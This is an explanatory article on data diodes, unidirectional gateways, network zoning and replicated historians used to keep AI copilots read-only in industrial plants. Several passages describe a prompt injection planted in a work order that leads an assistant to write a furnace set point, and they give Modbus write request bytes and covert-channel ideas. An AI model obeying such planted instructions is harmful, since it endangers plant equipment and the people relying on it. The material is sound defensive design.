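# One-way gateways and network zones that keep AI tools read-only in industrial plants

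## Plant control networks and what read-only access means

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the turbines of a power station, or the furnaces and columns of a refinery. These systems produce measurements around the clock, and plants increasingly send them to analytics software and to AI copilots, which are language-model assistants that answer operators' or engineers' questions and may call other software tools. A plant's owner may want such a tool to have access to all the data without being able to change anything in the plant. One way to do this is to send the data out through hardware that carries signals in only one direction, and to keep the tool in its own network zone. Whether that hardware is worth its price depends on how a command reaches a valve and on what people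 mean by a "read-only" tool.

### A measurement on its way up

A refinery furnace that heats crude oil might have a temperature sensor in the pipe where the hot oil leaves. Engineers usually sort the equipment between that sensor and the company's offices into the numbered levels of the Purdue model, with field devices at Level 0 and business systems at Levels 4 and 5.

The sensor, at Level 0, puts out a small voltage or current that represents the temperature. A rugged computer at Level 1, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), reads this signal. It compares the measured temperature with the set point, the temperature the operators want, and calculates how far to open the fuel valve. The valve is an actuator, a device that moves something in the physical world, so it also belongs to Level 0. This loop of sensor, controller and actuator runs without a person in it. NIST, the US standards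 institute, describes the loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

Level 2 is the supervisory system, which people use to monitor and direct many controllers at once. A single site typically uses a distributed control system (DCS). Pipelines, power grids and other widely spread operations use a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. In both, a server collects the readings and shows them on the operators' screens. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds.

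From there the temperature goes into the historian, a database that stores time-stamped measurements and events. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partners, places historians at Level 3 with the other site-wide systems. Real plants don't separate systems this neatly. NIST's general SCADA layout puts the historian on the same local network as the operators' screens, so software connected to that historian already has a connection into the network used by the machines that send commands.

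A planner in the office, at Level 4, may want last month's furnace temperatures, but the planner's computer should not be able to connect to any of the equipment described so far. A well-built plant has a demilitarized zone (DMZ) between Levels 3 and 4, which is a buffer network between the control network and the business network. NIST recommends a layout in which all traffic between the two sides goes through services inside the DMZ, and firewall rules stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. The planner's spreadsheet therefore queries a server in the DMZ for the temperatures.

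### A set point on its way down

Suppose the shift operator wants the oil five degrees hotter and types a new set point at a Level 2 screen. The supervisory server sends that number to the controller at Level 1, which stores it in place of the old one and calculates a wider valve opening. The fuel valve at Level 0 opens further. A little later the sensor registers hotter oil, and the new reading passes back up through the levels.

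The control network is the part of the OT network from which commands can reach controllers and equipment. Both people and software can send these commands. NIST's glossary uses "supervisory control" for any arrangement in which one computer program's output serves as the input to other controllers, such as an optimisation program that adjusts set points throughout the day. Engineers have more control than operators because they can replace the control logic itself from an engineering workstation.

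The controller may enforce upper and lower limits on a set point, if somebody configured them, but it does not otherwise check whether the value is sensible. NIST's list of accidental threats includes an operator who types 100 instead of 10 and an engineer who changes the live plant while believing it is the test system. Hazardous processes therefore often also have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Plants traditionally kept these systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, though NIST notes that some modern ones communicate with them. A safety system acts when a furnace is about to overheat, but not when a set point within the limits spoils the product or wastes fuel for a week.

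### Why the ability to connect matters so much

In an office network, a program that can reach a server normally still has to log in. Many industrial protocols were designed when only trusted equipment shared the network, and NIST notes that many of them have no authentication at any level.

Modbus, in use since 1979, is the standard example. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) describes how a client, such as a supervisory server, sends a request to a device and the device replies. Each request carries a one-byte function code that determines the action. Codes 1 to 4 read data, 5 and 6 write a single item, and 15 and 16 write several at once. The protocol organizes data into four tables. Discrete inputs and input registers are read-only, while coils (single bits) and holding registers (16-bit numbers) can be both read and written.

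Suppose the furnace's temperature set point is stored in the holding register at address 16. In hexadecimal, the request `03 00 10 00 01` reads one register, starting at that address. The request `06 00 10 00 01` writes the number 1 to that register, which changes the furnace's target temperature to 1. The two requests differ only in their first byte. Both are five bytes long and go to the same device, and on an Ethernet network they arrive at the same port, 502.

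Before acting on a request, the device follows a Modbus-IDA flow diagram to check that it supports the function code, that the address exists, and that the data value is valid. If all three checks pass, it executes the request. Otherwise, it returns an error code. The diagram has no step for checking who sent the request, so a device that follows it will execute any valid request from anyone who can connect to it.

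Reading over Modbus requires traffic in both directions. To learn a temperature, a client must first send a request to the device, and a network path that lets read requests in will also let write requests in unless something along the way inspects the function code. The specification also permits a manufacturer to map all four tables onto the same block of memory, so a number in a read-only table may also be writable under another function code.

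The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* include a remedy, a separate protocol called Modbus Security. It sends the old messages through the same encryption layer that web browsers use, authenticates both client and server with digital certificates, and runs on port 802. It helps only where the equipment at both ends supports it, and plants keep controllers for a very long time.

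WaterISAC's *Internet-Exposed Modbus* (2026), a notice from the US water sector's security-sharing body, summarises an analysis of more than 1,600 Modbus systems open to the internet. Many shared identical default configurations, certificates and unpatched software. The analysis covered only exposed systems, which are the worst kept, so we can infer little from it about the average plant. But it does show that the "trusted wire" assumption fails in practice. Attackers can read and change data on such devices without credentials, according to Security Affairs' *Internet-Exposed ICS Devices Raise Alarm for Critical Sectors*.

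NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory published in August with four other US agencies, describes attackers who look for Siemens controllers that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. The attackers use AI to write scripts around a freely available software library, then disguise the result as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts use Siemens' own S7comm protocol, not Modbus, and can read and write the controller's memory, configuration data and control logic. The agencies judge the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The disguise is a concern for anyone connecting a legitimate analytics tool, because the network and the controller gave full write access to a program with "monitoring" in its name.

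### What analytics and AI copilots do with plant data

Suppliers and operators mostly describe three jobs: finding faults, forecasting maintenance, and answering the questions of people who run the plant.

Fault-finding products look for departures from normal behaviour across many instruments at once. A conventional alarm compares one measurement with one fixed threshold, so it misses cases where each reading is acceptable but the combination is unusual. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement of September 2026, describes four AI agents for chemical and energy producers. The company says one of them uses models of how thousands of process variables normally move together to flag anomalies before conventional alarms go off. This requires a live feed from thousands of instruments.

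CISA gives a fictional example of maintenance forecasting in which a plant wants 30 days' warning of failures in an industrial generator so that it can cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The forecasting tool needs past sensor readings, maintenance records and enough computing power to process them in near-real time. None of these requires the tool to send anything to the generator. The risk CISA names is that a wrong forecast could lead someone to replace a good part too early.

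According to CISA, predictive models work mainly at Levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at Levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models inside the controller, for example to spot anomalies or balance loads |
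| 2 | SCADA, DCS, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise systems | Language models and agents for workflows, joint analysis of plant and office data |

Reading plant data and controlling the plant become harder to separate when software gives operating advice. In November 2026, the German chemicals company Evonik described how its Oxeno business uses AI to save energy and reduce CO₂ in its plants. It lists questions that operators face every day: which temperatures are optimal, how to run a distillation column, and what a change in raw material will do. A useful answer to any of these leads to a new set point, which a person can enter by hand or the software can send directly.

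Some suppliers are moving toward the second arrangement. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a system for the plastics producer Borouge International. A control room that operates autonomously has to be able to send commands, which a one-way export link would prevent. Such a link suits the many tools that are useful for the information they give people.

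### Three things that "read-only" can mean

In its weakest sense, read-only access means that someone has told the AI not to write to controllers. A copilot's standing instructions might include "never change a set point", and the model will usually comply. But a copilot acts by producing text that names a software tool and its inputs, which an ordinary program then executes. If one of the available tools can write to a controller, the network path and credentials are already in place, and only the instruction prevents a bad output from moving a valve.

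A stronger version uses software to block writes. The plant can give the copilot a database account without write permission, install a firewall that drops Modbus write commands (function codes 5, 6, 15 and 16), or switch on write protection in the controllers, which the NSA recommends for the Siemens models. As long as the blocking component is separate from the tool, the protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But messages can still travel towards the plant, and software decides which ones get through. The protection can therefore fail if that software is misconfigured, has an exploitable flaw, or has its settings changed during years of maintenance.

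In the strictest sense, read-only access means that no physical path exists for a write command. The link out of the plant contains a data diode, hardware that can physically carry data in only one direction, so a misconfigured rule cannot let a write command through that link. The diode also blocks read requests, so the tool cannot poll the plant for a value. Plant staff have to decide in advance what data the plant will send.

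A supplier can honestly put "read-only" on a data sheet in any of these senses. To find out which one applies, a buyer can ask whether an instruction in a prompt, a software setting, or the wiring would have to fail for a write to reach a controller.

### Where an unwanted command would come from

Even without an attacker, a language model can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false statement or value. CISA's guidance concludes that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A copilot with write access could send a value of 100 instead of 10, as a tired operator might, or mistakenly treat the live plant as a simulation and act on it. Instructions make such errors rarer, but a control outside the model, in software or hardware, blocks the resulting write regardless of why the model attempted it.

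Manipulated input can cause harm even when the model is functioning as designed. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. In a plant, the text could be in maintenance notes, alarm descriptions or a supplier's PDF manual. For example, an attacker could add a line to a work order telling the assistant to raise the furnace set point "as agreed with engineering". An instruction forbidding the change is a poor barrier because the model may follow the planted line instead. Attackers can also tamper with measurements, which can lead the model to a wrong diagnosis and a confident recommendation.

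An intruder who controls the computer running the copilot can ignore the AI and use the computer's network connections and stored passwords directly, bypassing any limits enforced by the copilot's own software. A firewall or a controller's write protection remains in place, but the intruder can take their time probing it from a machine that is allowed to communicate with the plant. If the only link runs through a data diode, the intruder can read whatever the plant exports but cannot send packets back through that link. An operator who trusts a false answer on the screen can still enter it at the console.

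## How a data diode allows traffic in one direction only

An ordinary fibre-optic link between two computers has two fibres, one for each direction. A transceiver at each end transmits with a light source and receives with a light sensor. A data diode leaves out one of the fibres. When a plant uses a diode to export data, light travels from the plant's transmitter to a sensor on the AI tool's side, and no fibre carries light back.

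### The optics

In the furnace example, a computer on the plant side puts the temperature reading into a packet and passes it to the transmitter as an electrical signal. The transmitter turns the signal into flashes of light, the fibre carries them to the sensor at the far end, and the sensor turns them back into an electrical signal for the receiving computer. An intruder who controls the receiving computer can make it send any packet, but the packet goes to a port with no fibre leading to the plant.

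In *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (1999), a report from Australia's defence research laboratory, Stevens calls that missing fibre the essential part of the device. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes diodes whose makers also remove the transmitter from the receiving end and the receiver from the sending end.

Much network equipment won't transmit unless it detects incoming light, because a dark receive port normally means a broken cable. With the return fibre gone, the plant-side transceiver would treat the link as dead. Stevens added a third transceiver only to send a steady carrier signal into the plant-side port. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, followed a neater design from a project called OSDD. They put a splitter on the sender's outgoing fibre,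 ran one branch to the receiver and looped the other back into the sender's own receive port, so the sender detects its own light and will transmit. They then covered the receiver's unused transmit port with electrical tape. The parts cost about $70.

Commercial diodes use the same principle in a sealed box. In the Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode from the Dutch company Fox Crypto, the port facing the plant has two fibres, so the plant's equipment detects a normal live link. Inside the box, a photocell turns the incoming light into an electrical signal, and a second light source sends it out again over a single fibre. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) lists two versions, for 1 and 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Neither contains firmware, programmable logic or memory, so an attacker cannot reprogram them.

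### Borrowed from secret networks

Defence agencies developed data diodes for a different purpose. People on a secret network need e-mail, files and sensor data from less secret networks but must not leak any of their own data, so they need a link that carries data only inwards. Stevens traces the research back to a 1988 paper on "digital diodes". In 1992 the Australian researcher Mark Anderson became the principal inventor of a system called Starlight, which was licensed to the company Tenix in 1996, according to DST Group, Australia's defence science agency. Sandia National Laboratories in the US came to the idea through arms control. According to its article *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, Curt Nilsen wanted to make unclassified monitoring data available to users of both classified and unclassified computers, and used a light-emitting diode facing a photodetector.

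A plant that exports data connects the same hardware the other way round. The secret network is the receiver and wants to keep its secrets. The plant is the sender and wants to keep outsiders away from its controllers. Stevens proposed this use in 1999 for cases where one of two networks is under tighter control than the other. Even a system administrator on the looser network could not hack into the tighter one through the diode, he argued, because data flows only one way. The sending side also has sole control over what it pushes across. The plant does give up the secrecy of whatever it sends. (Some plants also install diodes that point inwards, to bring in updates, which raises separate problems.)

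### Why TCP fails and what the proxies do

Most business software sends data over TCP, the protocol that makes internet connections reliable, and TCP cannot work across a diode. To open a connection, one computer sends a request, the other replies, and the first confirms the reply. Across a diode, the request arrives but the reply cannot return. The sender tries a few more times, then gives up without having sent any data. Even if a connection did open, TCP would still need acknowledgements from the receiver to know which packets to resend.

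Before a computer sends data to another machine on a local network, it usually broadcasts a request to find out which machine has a given address. No reply can return through a diode, so Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's address into the sender by hand for some of the programs they tested. They sent their data with UDP, a simpler protocol that transmits packets without checking whether a receiver is available.

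A plant's servers and an analytics package will not switch to UDP just because there is a diode between them. A unidirectional gateway therefore adds a proxy on each side, a program that stands in for the computer at the other end. Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?*, a vendor's explanation, describes normal two-way sessions on each side with a one-way link in between. For the furnace temperature, the steps are:

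1. The plant-side proxy opens a TCP session with a plant server, asks for the temperature, receives it and acknowledges it.
2. The proxy ends TCP's part there. It puts the value into a new one-way frame with a sequence number and a checksum, and sends the frame through the diode.
3. The proxy on the other side checks the frame and takes out the value.
4. That second proxy opens its own TCP session with the analytics software and delivers the value.

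The same arrangement works for Modbus because the plant-side proxy sends the read requests itself, on a schedule that plant staff set. With more elaborate proxies, a gateway can maintain a copy of an entire historian on the receiving side.

The acknowledgement the plant server gets is misleading, because it shows only that the value has reached the proxy next to it. In *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996) distinguish two consequences of having no acknowledgement from the far end. The sender doesn't know whether a message arrived, and it may delete its own copy before the receiver has one. Designers of one-way links have to deal with both.

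### Coping with lost packets

Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data through their $70 diode and counted the lost packets. On Linux, 99.99% of these had crossed the few metres of fibre safely and were then lost inside the receiving computer. Arriving packets wait in a buffer until a program collects them, and the buffer overflows if the program is too slow. The default Linux buffer was 213 kilobytes, which fills in under two milliseconds at 1 Gbit/s. All other causes together led to the loss of about one packet in every 50 million sent.

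The simplest remedy is a receiver that processes data as fast as it arrives. Story and den Besten got good results when one thread of the program read from the network and another wrote the data out. Larger packets helped on Linux because the program had fewer of them to handle. The other obvious measure is to limit the sender's rate, and Stevens built adjustable delays into his software for that purpose, but this doesn't always work. When the receiving program used one thread for both reading and writing, only 33% of transfers succeeded with a limit of 500 megabits per second (Mbit/s), compared with more than 99% with no limit.

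Some packets will still go missing, and the receiver needs to detect the loss. If the sender numbers its packets, the receiver can tell that 42 is missing when 43 arrives right after 41. Stevens' software used such numbers to list missing items. A person could pass the list to the sending side, where a second program resent the items from storage. Stevens warned against returning the list electronically, since that would create a possible covert channel in the forbidden direction.

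The receiver can detect a gap in the packet numbers only when a later packet arrives. If the fibre breaks, nothing arrives, and the receiver can't tell a dead link from a plant with no new data to send. A heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals, solves this because the receiver raises an alarm when it stops. Without one, an AI copilot could go on describing the last temperature it received as the current one. In a small version of this failure, one receiving program in Story and den Besten's tests ran for hours, apparently because it had missed the packet that announced the transfer.

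Forward error correction lets the receiver rebuild a lost packet without requesting it again. In the simplest form, the sender transmits three numbers, such as 4, 7 and 2, followed by their sum, 13. If the 7 is lost, the receiver recovers it by calculating 13 − 4 − 2. Real codes apply the same idea to large groups of packets. One setting of UDPcast, a file transfer program that Story and den Besten tested, adds 32 repair packets to every 128 data packets. This increases traffic by 25% and lets the receiver recover up to 32 lost packets per group.

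Plain repetition uses more bandwidth but is easier to build and to reason about. Suppose a plant sends 100 packets a second and loses 1 in 10,000 at random:

- 100 × 86,400 seconds = 8,640,000 packets a day
- 8,640,000 × 0.0001 = 864 lost packets a day

If the plant sends every packet twice, it loses a reading only when both copies are lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of that is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. The expected loss falls to 8,640,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.0864 readings a day, or about one every twelve days.

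That estimate holds only if the losses are independent. The expected daily loss is 864 × *c*, where *c* is the chance of losing the second copy when the first is lost. With independent losses, *c* is 0.0001. But an overflowing buffer drops whatever arrives until the program catches up, so if the copy follows right behind the original, *c* might be 0.5. The plant would then lose 432 readings a day despite the doubled traffic. Story and den Besten found that losses came in clusters, with up to 80 neighbouring packets missing in some runs and 109 in the worst. Their program, pydiode, therefore sends a block of 100 packets and then the whole block again, so each copy travels 100 packets behind its original. Bursts also hurt error correction, because a long one can remove more of a group than the repair packets can replace.

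At 100 packets a second, that spacing puts the copy one second behind. The low rate also makes overflow much less likely, since the default Linux buffer then covers a pause of roughly a second. If the only losses were the leftover ones, at 1 in 50 million, the plant would lose a packet about every six days even without repetition. But if the receiving computer takes five minutes to restart, it misses 30,000 readings along with their copies, and the plant can recover them only if the sending side stores the data and sends it again later.

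### Measured speed and reliability

Story and den Besten ran four programs on Linux, each transferring one gigabit of random data at a time, and counted a transfer as failed if the result differed from the original in any way. They tested each setting of netcat, UDPcast and lidi 10,000 times.

| Program | Success rate with little or no protection | Fastest setting at which no transfer failed | Average time at that setting |
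|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | None (it has no options for reliability) | – |
| UDPcast | 77–83% without error correction | 32 repair packets per 128, limit of 750 Mbit/s | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 99.29% with its default 2% of repair data | 50% repair data | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | 99.62% sending everything once, no rate limit | Everything sent twice, no rate limit | 2.35 s |

The times correspond to useful speeds of roughly 250 to 620 Mbit/s over gigabit equipment. The example plant sends 100 packets a second of 1,472 bytes each, which needs a little over 1 Mbit/s, so speed is unlikely to limit sensor readings. Video or bulk copying of old records could come closer to the link's capacity. Stevens cites 1998 experiments at his laboratory that used up to 98% of a 10 Mbit/s link without loss, after the researchers enlarged the receiver's buffers and gave its program priority.

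These figures are somewhat uncertain. Even with no failures in 10,000 transfers, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The researchers also used particular small PCs under laboratory conditions, and their Mac computers crashed repeatedly during long tests. Buyers have few other figures to rely on, though, because commercial vendors publish no reliability data, as Story and den Besten point out. Plant operators who care about missing readings should ask the vendor for loss figures at their own data rate, or measure losses during a trial.

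### Gateways, pumps and software "diodes"

Vendors use the word "diode" for products that differ in what can still travel towards the plant. The table assumes the plant is the sender.

| Arrangement | What keeps commands out | What can still travel towards the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bare data diode | No return fibre | Nothing |
| Unidirectional gateway | The same diode, with a proxy on each side | Nothing |
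| NRL pump | A trusted intermediary that returns only acknowledgements | Acknowledgements with randomised timing |
| Software "diode" | A program that blocks or discards incoming data | Depending on the product, connection control packets, encryption messages or status codes |

A bare diode and a gateway give the same protection against commands. The gateway is more convenient, but it adds two computers that need maintenance. An intruder on the AI side may exploit a flaw in the proxy there and take it over, but still can't send anything back through the diode to the plant.

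The US Naval Research Laboratory started work on the pump in 1993. Its designers wanted the sender to get acknowledgements back. Like other defence researchers, they were moving data from a less secret network to a more secret one, and they knew that even an empty acknowledgement can carry information through its timing. Suppose the receiver can acknowledge after either one or two milliseconds. The number of possible timing patterns then grows by a factor of about 1.618 with each added millisecond, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The base-2 logarithm of that factor gives the capacity, which is 0.69 bits per millisecond. At that rate, the five-byte Modbus request that changed the furnace's set point would take about 58 milliseconds to leak. This requires a cooperating program on the other side to measure the delays and decode them.

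The pump stands between the two networks and makes the timing much less useful. It stores each message, sends its own acknowledgement to the sender, and delivers the message to the receiver separately. It also keeps a moving average of how quickly the receiver accepts messages, and picks a random delay around that average before each acknowledgement. A slow receiver still slows the sender over time, which prevents overflows, but it has little influence on the timing of any single acknowledgement.

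One prototype built by Kang and colleagues treated a message as delivered once the receiver's TCP software had acknowledged it. This could happen before the application had stored the message, so the message could still be lost. They therefore decided to build later versions at the application level. NRL completed a hardware pump in January 2004, according to *The Pump* by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck.

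With a pump, plant operators would know that the data had arrived, but the pump has to process traffic from the AI side to produce its acknowledgements, and a flaw in that processing could open a path into the plant. Stevens described the diode as the limiting case of a pump, with no capacity in the reverse direction, and expected a pump to be significantly harder to evaluate than a diode.

Software "diodes" still receive return traffic, which is often easy to overlook. *Using Data Diodes*, the manual for the industrial data product Cogent DataHub, describes a "diode mode" that discards all incoming application data before processing it. This removes one large class of attacks, but the computer still has to handle TCP control packets and, where the plant uses encryption, the messages that set it up. According to the manual, attackers can still target those layers, whereas a hardware diode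 blocks such packets.

The German company infodas, an Airbus subsidiary, sells a more heavily protected product, the SDoT Software Data Diode. It runs on a microkernel, a very small operating system core that isolates the product's services from each other. Airbus (2025) advertises immediate status codes, which tell senders whether a transfer succeeded or failed, as an advantage over optical diodes. infodas itself describes a logical separation of networks with a "secure return channel". This feedback will appeal to operators who have struggled with silent data loss, but a product with a return channel is not a data diode in the strict sense. Its protection depends on software working correctly, as a firewall's does, even if the software is smaller and specialists have examined it more closely.

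The usual reason for using software instead of a hardware diode is cost. *SDN-Enabled Virtual Data Diode* proposes imitating a diode with programmable network equipment, because hardware diodes for every link may become too expensive as plants connect more devices.

### What a certificate covers

Makers of both kinds advertise certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker writes a security target, a document that states what the product does and under which conditions, and a licensed laboratory checks the product against it. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly the evaluators checked the product, but not what the maker claimed it does. A plus sign after the level means that the evaluators added requirements from outside the standard package.

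That explains how a software diode can hold a respectable certificate. BSI (2024), Germany's federal office for information security, certified the infodas product at EAL5 with additions, valid until December 2029. The Fort Fox diode has EAL7+, and Arbit Cyber Defence Systems announced the same level for its diode. Simple devices can reach the top level more easily because EAL7 requires a formally verified design, and these diodes have less to verify than most products. The Fort Fox policy has two rules: data may flow from upstream to downstream, and no data may flow back.

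The evaluators of that diode looked for physical ways around the second rule. The downstream port contains a light sensor whose output wire connects to nothing, so they checked whether a signal from the sensor could leak into the power supply. Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, reports that they spent ten days on such tests, using an instrument that measures how much a signal fades between two points. No signal from the downstream network reached the other connections.

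A certificate for the diode usually doesn't cover the rest of the gateway. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* (2005), from the US certification scheme, states that the servers and transfer software on either side were outside the evaluated product. It also covers only the secrecy of the receiving network, because that was the defence customers' concern. A plant operator wants to protect the sending network from interference. The same physics provides both protections, but a buyer may prefer a security target that explicitly covers the sending network, as the one for Fort Fox does.

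The one-way guarantee also depends on how the buyer installs and protects the diode. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that no other connection joins the two networks, that the site guards the diode as strictly as the more demanding side requires, and that nobody on the downstream network can control its power. The last condition matters because switching the diode off and on makes the light at the plant's port disappear and return, which an attacker could use to send a very slow signal back to the plant.

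### Checking the one-way property

With an open design such as Stevens', a person can check by eye that no fibre runs from the receiving side's transmit port to the sending side's receive port. Counting fibres is not enough, because some transceivers send and receive over a single fibre. Stevens rules out such transceivers for diodes and adds a check that nobody has replaced the receiving sensor with a part that can also transmit.

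Buyers cannot see the optics inside a sealed box, so they depend more on paperwork. The model number should match the certificate exactly, and staff should follow the maker's procedure for confirming that nobody tampered with the box in transit. Ton calls the product "critically dependent" on that delivery process and on site conditions.

Two simple tests are worth adding during installation. An engineer can send many packets from the AI side while recording everything that arrives on the plant side, and can unplug the downstream fibre to see whether the plant's port reacts. Any packet that arrives or any change in the port's link status means that information is getting back to the plant. Seeing neither is weaker evidence that traffic flows only one way, since a hidden return path might be inactive during the tests.

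The engineer should then trace every other cable between the two networks. In Story and den Besten's laboratory, an ordinary Ethernet cable also connected the two computers joined by the diode, so that the sender could control the receiver and automate the tests. The cable was harmless there, but if a contractor leaves one like it in a plant, an intruder can use it to bypass the diode.

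## How a replicated historian supplies an AI tool with plant data

An AI copilot needs stored readings to answer most questions about a plant. Explaining last night's pump failure, for example, requires values from several instruments, in order, from before and after the event. A unidirectional gateway can supply this history by feeding a replica historian, a copy of the plant's historian that people and programs outside the control network query instead of the original. Waterfall Security's *Unbreachable Access to OT Data* says the company's gateways work this way, with users working from the copies and never accessing the plant's own servers.

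### Building the copy

A historian stores each measurement under a tag, a name such as `P101.AMPS` for the current drawn by the motor of pump P-101. Each value has a timestamp and a quality code that marks the reading as good or doubtful. To be useful, a copy needs both the values and an up-to-date list of tags.

OPSWAT's *AVEVA PI Connector*, a vendor's manual, describes how one gateway copies the PI System, a historian from the industrial software company AVEVA. The data move in four steps:

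1. An agent, here an ordinary background program with no AI in it, runs on or near the plant's historian. It logs in and reads new values for the tags that plant staff have selected.
2. The agent hands the values to the plant-side half of the gateway, which sends them across the link. It also resends the list of tags at an interval that staff can set between 12 minutes and 2 hours.
3. A second agent on the outside receives the values and writes them into another PI database.
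4. The copilot's software logs in to that second database and queries it as it would query the original.

A competing product from Owl Cyber Defense sends current values, archived values and the database's structure over a single UDP connection, so it can build a PI database from scratch.

Plants also copy servers that use OPC UA, an industrial protocol that lets a client browse a server's variables by name, read them, and subscribe to changes. The plant-side half of the gateway subscribes to the plant's server as a client. The outside half runs a server with matching variables and updates each value as it arrives. The OPC Foundation's product listing *MetaDefender Optical Diode* (2026) gives a capacity of one million variables for OPSWAT's diode. A copied OPC UA server mainly supplies current values, so a copilot that has to explain past events still needs a historian.

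Replication can also run in one direction over an ordinary two-way network. Another AVEVA product, AVEVA Historian, copies data from a first-tier server to a second-tier one. According to AVEVA's *How replication is handled for different types of data*, the system never copies changes made on the second server back to the first. This restriction applies only to the replication software, so the network between the two servers may still carry other traffic towards the plant.

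### Why did the pump trip at 03:10?

Suppose pump P-101, which feeds oil to the refinery furnace, trips (shuts down automatically) at 03:10. At 08:00 an engineer asks the copilot why.

The copilot needs a tool server, an ordinary program that runs database queries for the language model. Suppliers increasingly build these with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI software to list and call the available tools. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built an MCP server for the PI System to help monitor its gas turbines, as AVEVA's *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries* describes. The server gives models access to tags, time series and event frames (records of when an event began and ended).

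The engineer's question goes to the model together with the list of tools. The model first outputs a call to a search tool with the text "P-101". The tool server runs the search on the replica and returns four tags: suction pressure (the pressure at the pump's inlet), motor current, bearing temperature and running state. The model then outputs a second call, for every stored value of those tags between 03:00 and 03:15. The tool server turns this into a history query, and the replica returns rows like these invented ones:

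| Time | Suction pressure (bar) | Motor current (A) | Bearing temperature (°C) | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:05:00 | 2.1 | 82 | 61 | Yes |
| 03:09:00 | 0.6 | 58 | 61 | Yes |
| 03:10:10 | 0.6 | 0 | 62 | No |
| 03:10:15 | 2.1 | 0 | 62 | No |

The model can use these rows to write an answer. The suction pressure fell 70 seconds before the pump stopped, while the bearing temperature barely changed, so a shortage of oil at the inlet is a more likely cause than a worn bearing. The pressure recovered as soon as the flow stopped, which fits a partly blocked strainer upstream. A careful answer also includes the tags and times, so that the engineer can check them, and a note that the replica held no alarm record to confirm which protection stopped the pump.

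The plant's equipment had sent the readings hours earlier, and neither the question nor the two queries reached the plant.

### A set point written to the copy

Suppose a work order contains an instruction, planted by an attacker, to raise the furnace's set point from 370 °C to 375 °C. The model reads the work order while looking for causes and outputs a call to write 375 to the set point's tag.

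In a sensible installation, a write call fails at once. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype set of MCP adapters for industrial protocols. When a configuration setting disables writes, the adapter returns a structured refusal that the model can interpret. AVEVA's OPC UA server for the PI System is read-only by default, according to the company's *Principles of Operation*, but an administrator can enable writing for a legitimate reason, such as letting a forecasting program store its predictions next to the measurements.

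If writing is enabled at both points, the server stores the value 375 and a timestamp in its own variable, which is all a write does according to AVEVA's *Current data reads and writes*. The furnace's controller still has 370. The write can't change anything beyond the replica, because the replication software on the outside only receives and the diode has no fibre to carry a message back.

The same kind of call can change values on a live controller if it is addressed to one. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a demonstrator in which a workstation connects directly to a Siemens S7-1500 controller. A user types a request, the model selects a tool and its inputs, and an OPC UA client writes the new value to a variable on the controller, such as "motorspeed".

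A write that stops at the replica can still mislead people. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write*, an OPC UA server that can only write to an intermediate system should report a success code indicating that the write was not verified. But software on the replica may treat its own database as the final destination and report plain success, and the copilot may then tell the engineer that the furnace is now set to 375 °C.

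The false number can also persist. Historians often store a new value only when a measurement changes, and a set point may stay the same for a whole shift, so the plant might not send 370 again for hours. In OPSWAT's product, the routine that repairs gaps in the copy adds missing values but by default doesn't delete extra ones. An administrator can let it delete values that exist only on the replica, but it would then also delete any forecasts the other program stored under the replicated tags. Keeping replicated tags read-only and storing predictions under separate names is simpler.

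### How old the newest value is

A one-minute delay makes no difference to the pump question, which is asked five hours later. The same delay matters more when an operator asks what the furnace is doing now. The budget below adds up the longest wait at each stage for a quick arrangement and a slow one.

| Stage | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Control system reads the sensor | 1 s | 60 s |
| Historian stores the value | 1 s | 5 s |
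| Plant-side agent collects it | 1 s | 10 s |
| Value crosses the link | 0.4 s | 1 s |
| Outside agent writes it to the replica | 0.6 s | 5 s |
| **Age of the value when it reaches the replica** | **4 s** | **81 s** |
| Queries on the replica | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| Two tool calls and an answer from the model | 1.5 s | 45 s |
| **Age of the value when the answer appears** | **5.6 s** | **127 s** |

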